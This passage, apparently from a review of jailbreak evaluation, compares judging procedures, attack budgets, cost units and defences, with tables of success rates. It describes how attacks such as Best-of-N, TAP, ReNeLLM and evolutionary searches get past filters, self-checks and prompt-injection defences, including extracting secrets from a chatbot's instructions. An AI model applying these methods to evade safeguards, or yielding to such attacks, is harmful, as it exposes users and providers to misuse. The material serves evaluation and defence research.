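StrongREJECT measures how useful an answer looks, not whether its instructions would work or how much harm they could do. A detailed answer to a trivial request can therefore score as highly as one to a dangerous request, and some benchmarks include requests that are barely harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite one benchmark's request for tips on using adult dating apps. They also judged that only one of that benchmark's ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

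### Eight attacks and three judging procedures

Nguyen and colleagues show how much these choices can change a benchmark's results. They ran eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. They judged the responses in three ways: by matching refusal phrases, with a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and with Qwen3 30B, a general language model that applied StrongREJECT's criteria. Scores above 0.5 from Qwen3 30B counted as successes. The table gives the average over the three target models.

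| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training text | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (stories within stories) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
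| Examples of harmful answers before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first under two of the procedures and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses to this attack and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrase, so the first procedure counted them as successes.

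The classifier was more lenient than the StrongREJECT criteria on translation, which it gave a much higher rate, but stricter on DeepInception, where it counted no response as a success. Phrase matching can also miss successes. On Vicuna, the persuasion attack scored 92% by phrase matching and 100% by the StrongREJECT criteria, perhaps because some answers included a stock refusal phrase and then complied.

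The last column isn't a reliable ranking of the attacks either. The persuasion attack came first when Qwen3 30B was the judge, but the same model had written that attack's prompts, and nobody had validated it as a judge. The attacks were also allowed different numbers of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and don't claim statistical significance.

They also tested repetition without any attack. When asked once, Llama 2 had complied with none of the 50 plain requests under all three procedures. After 100 responses to each unchanged request, at temperature 0.8, the success rate was 100% by refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria. Some responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. In an informal manual review, about 42% of the requests were found to have received a harmful answer.

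A third experiment changed the search instead of the judge. On Vicuna, with the StrongREJECT criteria, rewriting had succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting had used five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception only one attempt. When the researchers limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five attempts, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The limit reduced both the number of attempts and the number of starting points for rewriting, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

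Published comparisons can be even more uneven. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 paper that reported 89% for its own method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for GCG. The 89% was measured with 392 responses per request, and the 31% with one.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for people to read the flagged responses, as they did in the original Best-of-N study, though this exposes them to harmful material. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have five labellers assess 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. At that price, reviewing one flag for each of 159 requests would cost about $290, but reviewing all of Granite Guardian's flags in Biroli's run would cost about $320,000. A cheaper option is to review flags as they arrive and resume the search after each false one, which takes longer and requires more attempts. Reviewers should also read a sample of unflagged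 responses to find what the judge misses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting a success. If 22% of flags are correct and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is correct rises from 22% with one flag to 92% with ten. But on Biroli's hardest requests, where about 2% of Granite Guardian's flags were correct, the chance with ten flags would be only about 19%. Collecting more flags also takes more attempts.

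Adding judges has drawbacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. In Biroli's audit, requiring two judges to agree gave 88% precision but kept only about 15% of the harmful responses that either judge had caught.

Another remedy is to validate the whole procedure, including how the search selects responses, because a judge that is accurate on one sample may be less accurate on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it and 51.9% of the time on the full set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and found that JADES performed best, followed by StrongREJECT. JADES, which breaks each request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each, had false-positive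 rates of 5.8% and 3.9%.

Those rates are much too high for a long search, but the second set contained no refusals. If one response in 40 is a harmless non-refusal, and the judge flags 3.9% of those but none of the refusals, its false-positive rate over all responses is about 0.1%. A tester therefore has to measure the rate separately for each attack and target model, on the mix of responses that the attack produces, as Chouldechova and colleagues advise.

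To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a judge must grade about 3,000 known harmless responses without an error. If each request gets 10,000 attempts, keeping false successes below 10% of requests requires a rate of about 0.001%, which would take more than 280,000 harmless responses to show. With that many attempts, it is usually cheaper to have people review the flagged responses. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using a separate judge for the final results, so that a search can't benefit from exploiting the first judge's mistakes. This adds a second round of judging and helps only if the two judges make different mistakes.

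Testers should also state how harmful a response must be to count as a successful attack. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish breaking a policy, failing to refuse, giving useful help and completing a harmful task. One definition won't suit every request, because a harassing message can do harm as soon as the model writes it, while instructions may have to be correct to do any. Writing separate definitions takes specialists' time and makes the results harder to compare with older ones. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds avoids relying on a single cut-off, but the tester then has to validate the judge at each one.

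## Comparing attacks at equal cost

Two success rates aren't comparable if one attack had far more attempts per request than the other, even with a perfect judge. A fair comparison gives every attack the same requests, target settings, judge and budget. The target settings include the temperature, the maximum response length and, for reasoning models, the amount of reasoning allowed.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attacks under such rules in *Fair ASR*. They used HarmBench's 200 standard requests, five target models at temperature 0, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 as the judge, and a limit of 100 attempts per request. Every response from the target counted as an attempt, including refusals, blocked responses and those collected during an attack's warm-up. All the attacks that needed a language model to write prompts used the same 7-billion-parameter model, so that none gained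 an advantage from a stronger one.

Rules like these can still favour one attack over another. For example, setting the target's temperature to 0 removes nearly all the variation in its sampling, which lowered Best-of-N's success rate in Hughes and colleagues' tests.

### How success curves cross

Suppose each attempt with attack A succeeds with probability 0.02 on every request. Each attempt with attack B succeeds with probability 0.9 on a tenth of the requests and 0.001 on the rest.

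| N | ASR@N, attack A | ASR@N, attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9% |
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 87% | 19% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

B leads for the first five attempts, and A leads from the sixth onward. B almost immediately breaks the tenth of requests that are easy for it and then makes slow progress, while A has the same chance per attempt on every request it hasn't yet broken. A tester who made one attempt per request would find B more than four times as effective as A, but one who made 100 attempts per request would find A more effective.

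Feng and colleagues measured a crossing of this kind on GPT-4.1-mini. They compared the random typos of Best-of-N with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the typos overtook it at $N = 15$. By 1,000 attempts, the typos had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to HarmBench's classifier. On Llama 3.1 8B, ADV-LLM still led at 1,000 attempts, with 100% against 97.6%. Its developers had trained it on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that model.

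He and colleagues also found that which attack did better on Llama 3.1 8B depended on the number of attempts. After five attempts, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. After 100, TAP had succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. The table gives success rates at 100 attempts for some of the attacks they tested. Its last column gives the average number of attempts per request, counting each request that never succeeded as 100.

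| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five targets | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |

ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it inside a made-up task, did best by a wide margin. Best-of-N came second on average, even though it does not use the results of earlier attempts. It did much worse than TAP on GPT-4o.

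TAP also did better on newer commercial models when each attack had few attempts. In a separate test with 20 attempts at each of 100 requests and a stricter judge, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5, 12% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 7%, 2% and 12% for Best-of-N. Hughes and colleagues ran Best-of-N 10,000 times per request, so these results don't show which attack would do better with many more attempts.

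The target also affects how much a larger budget matters. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests an attack that revises its prompts using detailed feedback from a judge. On five open models, its average success rate was already 84.4% after 10 attempts and rose only to 86.8% after 40. On Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose from 14% after five attempts to 31% after 40, compared with 25% for TAP. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports that an evolutionary search also gained little on two open models when the budget doubled from 10 attempts to 20. On weak targets, most attacks reach similar success rates at a large budget, so a comparison at that budget doesn't show which attack is better.

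### Choosing a unit of cost

A budget can limit attempts, tokens, computation, money or time. Suppose parallel sampling succeeds on a request with 100 attempts sent at once, each using 400 tokens. A sequential search succeeds on the same request with 20 attempts of 600 tokens, each written after the response to the previous one. Before each attempt, the search's attacking model rereads the conversation so far, processing 4,000 tokens.

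Suppose also that the target has 70 billion parameters and costs $5 per million tokens, the attacking model has 7 billion and costs $0.20, and every call takes ten seconds. Leaving out the judge, the costs are:

| Unit | Parallel sampling | Sequential search |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 20 |
| Tokens, both models | 40,000 | 92,000 |
| Computation (trillions of operations) | 5,600 | 2,800 |
| Money | $0.20 | $0.08 |
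| Elapsed time | 10 seconds | 400 seconds |

Sampling uses fewer tokens and less time, while search uses fewer attempts, less computation and less money. Including the judge in the comparison would favour search, since sampling produces five times as many responses to grade.

He and colleagues prefer to count attempts. Every black-box attack makes them, and anyone can count them, even on a closed model. Providers also limit them and may suspend an account that sends many suspicious prompts, so an attacker may run out of attempts before money. But this count treats a one-line refusal and a long reasoned answer as equally costly.

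Measuring cost in tokens accounts for length. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that reimplements published attacks, plots each attack's success rate against its average tokens per query. PAIR had a high success rate but used far more tokens than some other attacks with competitive rates, including ReNeLLM. Converting tokens to money makes the cost easier to understand, but the result goes out of date when prices change.

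Parallel sampling is faster than sequential search as long as the provider accepts many prompts at once. If a rate limit allows only one prompt every ten seconds, the 100 attempts in the example take nearly 17 minutes, and the sequential search finishes first.

### Counting the attacker's own model calls

An attack can save attempts by doing more work before it contacts the target. ReNeLLM uses a classifier to check that each rewritten prompt still expresses the harmful request. If the check fails, the attacking model rewrites the prompt again, and He and colleagues allowed up to ten rewrites. In their 20-attempt test, ReNeLLM made an average of 19 calls to its attacking model per request, TAP made about 50, and Best-of-N made none.

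*Break Me If You Can* (2026) combines calls to the target and the attacking model, and reports 26.4 calls per successful jailbreak for TAP, 35.3 for PAIR and 7.9 for its own method. The 7.9 includes calls to repair badly formatted output but not calls to the judges. A combined count treats a call to a small model on the attacker's own computer the same as one that a provider can monitor. For this reason, He and colleagues report the two kinds of call separately. They found that no attack driven by a language model used the fewest calls of both kinds.

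### Putting different attacks on one computation axis

Computation gives a way to compare attacks that do very different kinds of work. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, estimate it with a standard approximation. If a model has $P$ parameters and processes $L$ tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is

$$C \approx 2PL.$$

The comparison adds up the operations used by the target, the attacking model and the judge. One step of GCG takes many more operations than one ordinary attempt, because the version tested runs the target on 128 candidate strings and also computes a gradient, which counts as three more runs. For a 7-billion-parameter target and a 100-token prompt, one GCG step takes about 183 trillion operations, while writing a 250-token response takes about 3.5 trillion.

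The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on HarmBench. The template attack disguises the request with a randomly chosen handwritten template at each step. The last column gives the average computation used per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests.

| Attack | Broken within 10 steps | Trillions of operations to break half |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 |
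| Templates | 94% | 22.8 |

PAIR broke slightly more requests within ten steps, but the templates needed about 40% less computation to break half of them. GCG needed more than ten times as much computation as either.

The absolute figures are doubtful. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, processed at least 1,800 tokens per response on average. That would take about 29 trillion operations, more than the table gives for the entire template attack. Correcting the figures would bring the two attacks that use less compute closer to GCG, but GCG would still use by far the most.

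The unit matters most for attacks that search on another model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized GCG strings on Qwen2.5 0.5B and then used them on Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The search ran on the small model, so counting only attempts on the target would miss nearly all of the attack's computation. More computation helped little, because the success rate soon levelled off well below 50%.

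In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) compare four kinds of attack by computation: gradient-based optimisation, refinement by a language model, repeated sampling and genetic search. They fit each attack's results with a saturating exponential, which in its simplest form is

$$S(C) = S_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C/C_0}\right).$$

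Here $S$ is the success score, $C$ the computation spent, $S_{\max}$ the level at which success stops rising, and $C_0$ the computation needed to reach about 63% of that level. These curves can also cross. If one attack has a ceiling of 60% and $C_0 = 10$, and another has a ceiling of 90% and $C_0 = 100$, the first leads 38% to 9% at $C = 10$, but the second leads 86% to 60% at $C = 300$.

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran found that prompting attacks tended to use computation more efficiently than optimisation attacks. To find out why, they started both kinds from the same prompt and found that the prompting attacks' next changes improved it more. They also found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so the mix of requests also affects how much computation an attack is measured to need.

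Their result agrees with Ehghaghi and colleagues' finding that GCG is expensive. Neither comparison counts the human work of writing the templates and designing the attacks, which He and colleagues list as a cost missing from their own count.

### Spreading the cost of a search over many requests

Some searches produce something reusable, such as a suffix or a trained attacking model. If the search costs $S$ attempts and each later request needs $c$ more, the average cost over $m$ requests is

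$$\frac{S}{m}+c.$$

One of Lapid and colleagues' genetic searches took 50,000 attempts to produce a string meant to work on many requests. Suppose the string then breaks any request in one attempt, while a fresh search needs 100 attempts each time. The string takes fewer attempts in total only after about 505 requests. For a single request, it takes about 500 times as many attempts as a fresh search, so a comparison has to state how many requests the string is used for.

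In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) studied this trade-off for an attacker who has 70 published jailbreaks and must choose among them. Trying every jailbreak on all 9,036 of their training requests would take more than 630,000 attempts. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. Their program tries one jailbreak per training request, 9,036 attempts in all, and gradually favours the ones that work.

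Thompson sampling, one of the methods tested, keeps a probability distribution for each jailbreak's success rate. In its usual form, it draws a random value from each distribution, tries the jailbreak with the highest value, and updates that jailbreak's distribution with the result. A jailbreak with few trials has a wide distribution, so the method sometimes tries it again even after early failures.

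Shukla and colleagues then tested what the program had learned on 1,239 new requests and 15 open-weight models. With one attempt per request, Thompson sampling improved the success rate by 37% over choosing a jailbreak at random, and EXP3, another bandit method, improved it by about 27%. With five attempts per request, the best average success rate was 97%. The models complied with about 44% of the requests without any jailbreak, so the jailbreaks account for only part of that figure.

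The bandit methods' advantage depended on the training attempts, and their success rates fell considerably when they had to learn during the test itself. However, an attacker can do the training on a different model. EXP3 reached an 87% success rate on Gemma 3 27B after training on the 12-billion-parameter version, 2 percentage points less than after training on the 27B model. In a small trial on Grok, a commercial model, attacks using choices learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time.

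A simpler plan with the same 9,036 attempts is to try every jailbreak on 129 requests and keep the best. In a test by Shukla and colleagues on Llama 3.1 70B, this plan picked a jailbreak with a 5.1% success rate, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%, but they had deliberately ordered the requests to make this plan choose badly. With 129 randomly chosen requests, the standard error of each jailbreak's measured success rate would be at most about 4 percentage points, so the plan would usually find a good one. The main comparison shows that learning which jailbreaks work is better than choosing blindly, but it doesn't show that a bandit method is needed to learn this.

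### Reporting curves, first successes and uncertainty

Because curves cross, a report should give ASR@N at every budget up to the largest one tested, along with the other costs. Scores that combine success and cost in one number can hide the crossing. For example, *TRACE* (2026) calculates the cost per successful jailbreak by dividing the average number of attempts per request by the success rate. If testing stops at the first success, attack A in the earlier example takes 50 attempts per success at any budget. Attack B takes 11 with a budget of one attempt and about 460 with a budget of 100.

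Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead reduce the credit for late successes, because each extra call to the target gives its defenders another chance to notice the attack. A success after $K$ additional steps, out of a possible $K_{\max}$, scores

$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{K_{\max}}\right)^2.$$

An immediate success scores 1, and the latest possible success scores 0.8. On three open models, this scoring lowered GCG's success rates by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and PAIR's by 3.4 to 12. But PAIR's adjusted rate was exactly 80% of its original rate on every model, so every success received the full penalty. Menon and Cheng ran PAIR for all 20 rounds each time, so its score doesn't measure how early it could have succeeded.

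The number of attempts before the first success is more informative, but only if the report also accounts for requests that never succeeded. With a budget of 100, the invented attacks give these results:

| Attempts before first success | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Median, broken requests only | 29 | 2 |
| Mean, unbroken requests counted as 100 | 43 | 86 |
| Median, all requests | 35 | over 100 |

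The first row makes B look much faster because it leaves out the four-fifths of requests that B failed to break. The second row shows the measure that He and colleagues use, which avoids this error but depends on the budget. The median over all requests doesn't change with the budget once the attack has broken half of them. If it has broken fewer than half, we know only that the median is above the budget.

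On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP's 17-point lead at five attempts is well outside the margin of error for 200 requests. Best-of-N's lead at 100 attempts is only 4.5 points, or nine requests. That lead could be due to chance, since the 95% margin of error would be about 4.7 points if the two sets of results were independent.

Because both attacks faced the same requests, a better estimate keeps each request's results for both attacks together. The tester draws requests at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the curves, and repeats this many times. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of requests, but not how much it would change if the tester ran the attacks again. Measuring that requires complete reruns, and Ehghaghi and colleagues did ten for each combination of attack, target and benchmark.

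## Defences under repeated and adaptive attack

A defence can be measured by how many more attempts it forces an attacker to make. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. For a request with $p = 0.01$, this lowers the per-attempt success probability to 0.0001. The attacker's chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%, but after 10,000 attempts it is back at 63%. If a filter stops a share $s$ of successful attempts, the attacker needs

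$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is 20 times as many for a filter that stops 95%, and 1,000 times as many for one that stops 99.9%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of getting past the filter. Suppose instead that the filter always passes prompts for one request in 100 and always blocks the rest. It still stops 99% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, but at most 1% of the requests can ever succeed, however many attempts the attacker makes. Two defences with the same blocking rate can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent attacker.

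### Self-checks give a new verdict on every attempt

Zhang and colleagues found that one defence can stop more attempts than another yet fail on at least as many requests. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on Gemma 2 9B, using the same re-expressed form of a request on every attempt. The counts of successful attempts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Defence | Attempts stopped | Successful attempts | Requests broken |
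|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, a self-check | 99.8% | 23 of 10,000 | 12 of 100 |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier | 95.6% | 444 of 10,000 | 10 of 100 |

Attacks broke the self-check on 12 requests and the classifier on 10, a gap too small to rank the two defences. They succeeded 23 times in total against the self-check, about two per broken request, and 444 times against the classifier, about 44 per broken request. The extra successes add little for an attacker who needs only one harmful answer per request.

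Some defences, including SAGE, have the target model assess a request and answer it in a single response, so the verdict can change between attempts. If the model judges a particular harmful request safe 2% of the time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 100 times has an 87% chance of getting that verdict at least once.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by lowering the target's temperature from 1 to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from both the assessment and the answer. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, which asks a similar question of a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. The table shows how many of 100 requests the attack succeeded on at each temperature.

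| Target model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

SAGE's losses shrank by a larger proportion than SelfDefend's on all four models, though the difference for the largest model could be due to chance. Temperature also affects how readily a model complies, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of repeated verdicts.

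The table also shows that SAGE's effectiveness depends on the model it protects. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B refused in 97% of attempts when given SAGE's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B often wrote the requested assessment and continued, explicitly refusing in only a third of attempts.

Zhang and colleagues recommend screening the request in a separate, deterministic call instead of combining the check with the answer. A separate call adds delay and computation and may increase refusals of harmless requests, but they measured only its effect on attacks. Their success rates also include many answers of little practical use. In another run against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 67 requests, but only 24 of them produced specific, usable details.

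### Separate classifiers and input normalisation

A separate classifier is weak against a different kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of spending 100 attempts per request on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompts sent | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain request, unchanged | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Random typos | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Rewordings by a language model | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
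| The re-expressed request, unchanged | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| The re-expressed request, reworded each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The self-check failed when the request took a different form, and varying the wording as well made no clear difference. The classifier mostly blocked attacks that used a fixed prompt but failed when the wording changed, because each new wording was another chance for it to make a mistake. Rewording worked much better than typos against the classifier, although typos had worked better with no defence. A tester who tried only the original Best-of-N attack would have concluded that both defences were fairly strong.

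Because the two defences fail in different ways, Zhang and colleagues suggest using them together. They haven't tested this combination against the attack in the last row, which succeeds on more than half of the requests when either defence is used alone.

Input normalisation is meant to remove variation from a prompt before it reaches a classifier. Zhang and colleagues built a normaliser that standardises character codes, letter case and spacing, but the 100 typo versions of a request all remained different from one another. Lower-casing "The meusum opens at nnie" removes any random capitals but leaves the scrambled letters and any replaced characters. With this normaliser and the WildGuard classifier in place, at least one typo version got past the filter for 93 of the 100 requests, though the target model then refused many of them. Correcting the spelling might remove more of the variation,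 but it could also damage code, names and text in other languages. Developers can check how well a normaliser works by counting the distinct prompts that remain.

Another defence, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the prompt five times and takes a majority vote on the responses. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it reduced the share of successful attempts from about 50% to 33%, but the number of requests with at least one successful attempt fell by only two and four out of 100, respectively. On Gemma 2 9B, that number fell from 97 to 54. The test gave SemanticSmooth an advantage, because the defence's internal judge saw the original request instead of the re-expressed one.

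### Asking a model about the prompt several times

Combining several verdicts on the same prompt reduces the effect of chance. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested such a method against Best-of-N. A separate language model reads the prompt and decides whether it is dangerous to answer or appears to be a jailbreak. The model judges each prompt five times if it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 25 times if it is the less consistent Llama 3 8B. Each "yes" scores +2 and each "no" scores −1, and a positive total blocks the prompt.

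When the model gives five verdicts on a prompt, two "yes" answers are enough to block it. If the model recognises a dangerous prompt 90% of the time, the prompt gets past a single verdict 10% of the time and past five independent verdicts about 0.05% of the time. Repeating the check doesn't help with a prompt that the model consistently misreads.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the filter on four sets of augmented prompts: 1,045 successful prompts from the original Best-of-N study, 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures from their own replication, and 1,590 new random ones. With either model, the filter blocked between 99.5% and 100% of each set. It could block prompts that had jailbroken the same model when it was responding to them normally, so a model that answers a garbled request may still classify it as harmful when asked to assess it.

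They expect the filter to make Best-of-N about 500 times harder, although the 99.7% average blocking rate they cite implies a factor of about 330. With a factor of 500, 10,000 attempts against the filter would be only as effective as 20 without it. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts that the attack would then succeed on about 26% of requests instead of 78%.

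That estimate assumes the filter is equally likely to miss any request. The seven augmented prompts that the Claude version missed came from only four requests, all for offensive or misleading writing. An attacker might therefore succeed quickly with a few such requests but make much slower progress on the others.

The defence rarely refused ordinary prompts in a small test. The Claude version refused none of 250, and the Llama version refused one (0.4%). With a sample this size, the true rates could be as high as 1.5% for Claude and 2.2% for Llama. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that typos make a prompt look suspicious, but they didn't test harmless prompts with typos, so the false-refusal rate for people who type badly is unknown.

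All the attack prompts were found by search or drawn at random, without taking the filter into account. The results show that the filter stops ordinary Best-of-N prompts, but not how well it would work against an attacker who searches for prompts that get past both the filter and the target model.

### What combined defences cost ordinary users

Combining several filters catches more attacks but also gives each harmless prompt more chances to be refused. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences and many combinations of them, allowing between 5 and 80 attempts per request depending on the type of attack. They recommend three combinations:

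| Combination | Average cut in success rate | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Borderline harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input classifiers | 86.7% | −9.6% | None | 1.2% |
| Two input and two output classifiers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 seconds | 7.2–8.0% |
| The same, with a safety reminder and a third output classifier | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 seconds | 7.6–8.0% |

The cuts are relative, so a 95% cut would lower a 60% success rate to 3%. Luo and Han measured them on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then found cuts of 85% to 100% on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred the defended model's answers to a reference model's.

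The last column gives the two newer models' results on 250 harmless prompts designed to look dangerous. Without a defence, neither model refused any of them. Everyday prompts would probably trigger fewer false refusals, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.4% for prompt evaluation. They may be more relevant, however, for an application whose users often ask about medicines or computer security.

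Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences. The cuts are therefore probably larger than a developer should expect against an attacker who knows about the filters.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is built or adjusted to defeat the specific defence under test. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defences' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, in tests that used fixed lists of old attack prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets.

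The 12 defences covered four approaches: adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on attacks, filtering inputs or outputs, and using hidden tests to check whether planted instructions have taken over the model. For eight of them, the researchers used an evolutionary search in which a language model wrote the mutations. They ran it on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with up to 800 queries per scenario. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an AI agent works with tools while exposed to planted text meant to misdirect it. For the other four defences, they mainly trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. That attack had a 100% success rate against circuit breaking, compared with 52% for plain Best-of-N in Hughes and colleagues' experiment.

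Testing with fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, as it did for two of the prompting defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's instructions after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

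That headline figure doesn't hold for every model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with spotlighting, 69% with sandwiching and 75% with no defence. The fixed attacks succeeded in 0% in all three cases, so testing with them alone would have made even the undefended model look secure.

The results on Gemini 2.5 Pro show what several of the defences cost as well as what they stopped:

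| Defence | User's tasks completed | Fixed attacks | Evolutionary search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

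PIGuard resisted best, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many of its user's tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On the 29 scenarios that both the people and the search attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

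### Whether unlimited computation is a fair assumption

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. They ask whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. This is a common standard in computer security, and in their view a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

The standard makes sense when one success could do great harm, or when an attacker can spread the cost of a search over many uses. It is less suitable for a defence that aims only to make attacks more expensive. Hughes and colleagues reported spending $9 to succeed on about half of their requests to GPT-4o. A filter that forced an attacker to make 500 times as many attempts could raise the cost to as much as $4,500, which would deter many people even though a wealthy attacker could pay it.

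Most of the defences in the table fail by this weaker standard too. They raised the median number of queries needed for a successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to between 14 and 46, which hardly hinders an attacker. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effect of the stronger defences. They also exclude the computation used by the attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget.

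The attackers had some advantages that an ordinary user would lack. Against the filters, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Knowing a defence's design also helped, as the search beat MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Keeping a design secret may therefore slow an attacker down, but most attacks still worked in this case.

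### A longer evolutionary attack on prompt-injection defences

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested how defences hold up over a longer search. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing. They put three made-up secrets, such as a database access code, in the instructions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evolutionary attacker using the same model then tried to extract the secrets.

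Each round has ten prompts. After the first round, the attacker rewrites the five highest-scoring prompts, uses patterns in the chatbot's responses to write others, and tries strategies it has rarely or never used. The fitness score adds 0.3 for each secret revealed, 0.1 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each long phrase copied from its instructions.

After 25 rounds, no single defence had leaked all three secrets. The researchers then continued for up to 500 rounds, stopping when a response scored at least 0.9.

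| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and a classifier on the input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of these together | Not broken in 500 |

Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round, so a short test would have given little warning. The last defence to break had scored no higher than 0.05 after 25 rounds. The order of the defences may be partly due to luck, because the researchers repeated the long test only for the two configurations that included the output filter.

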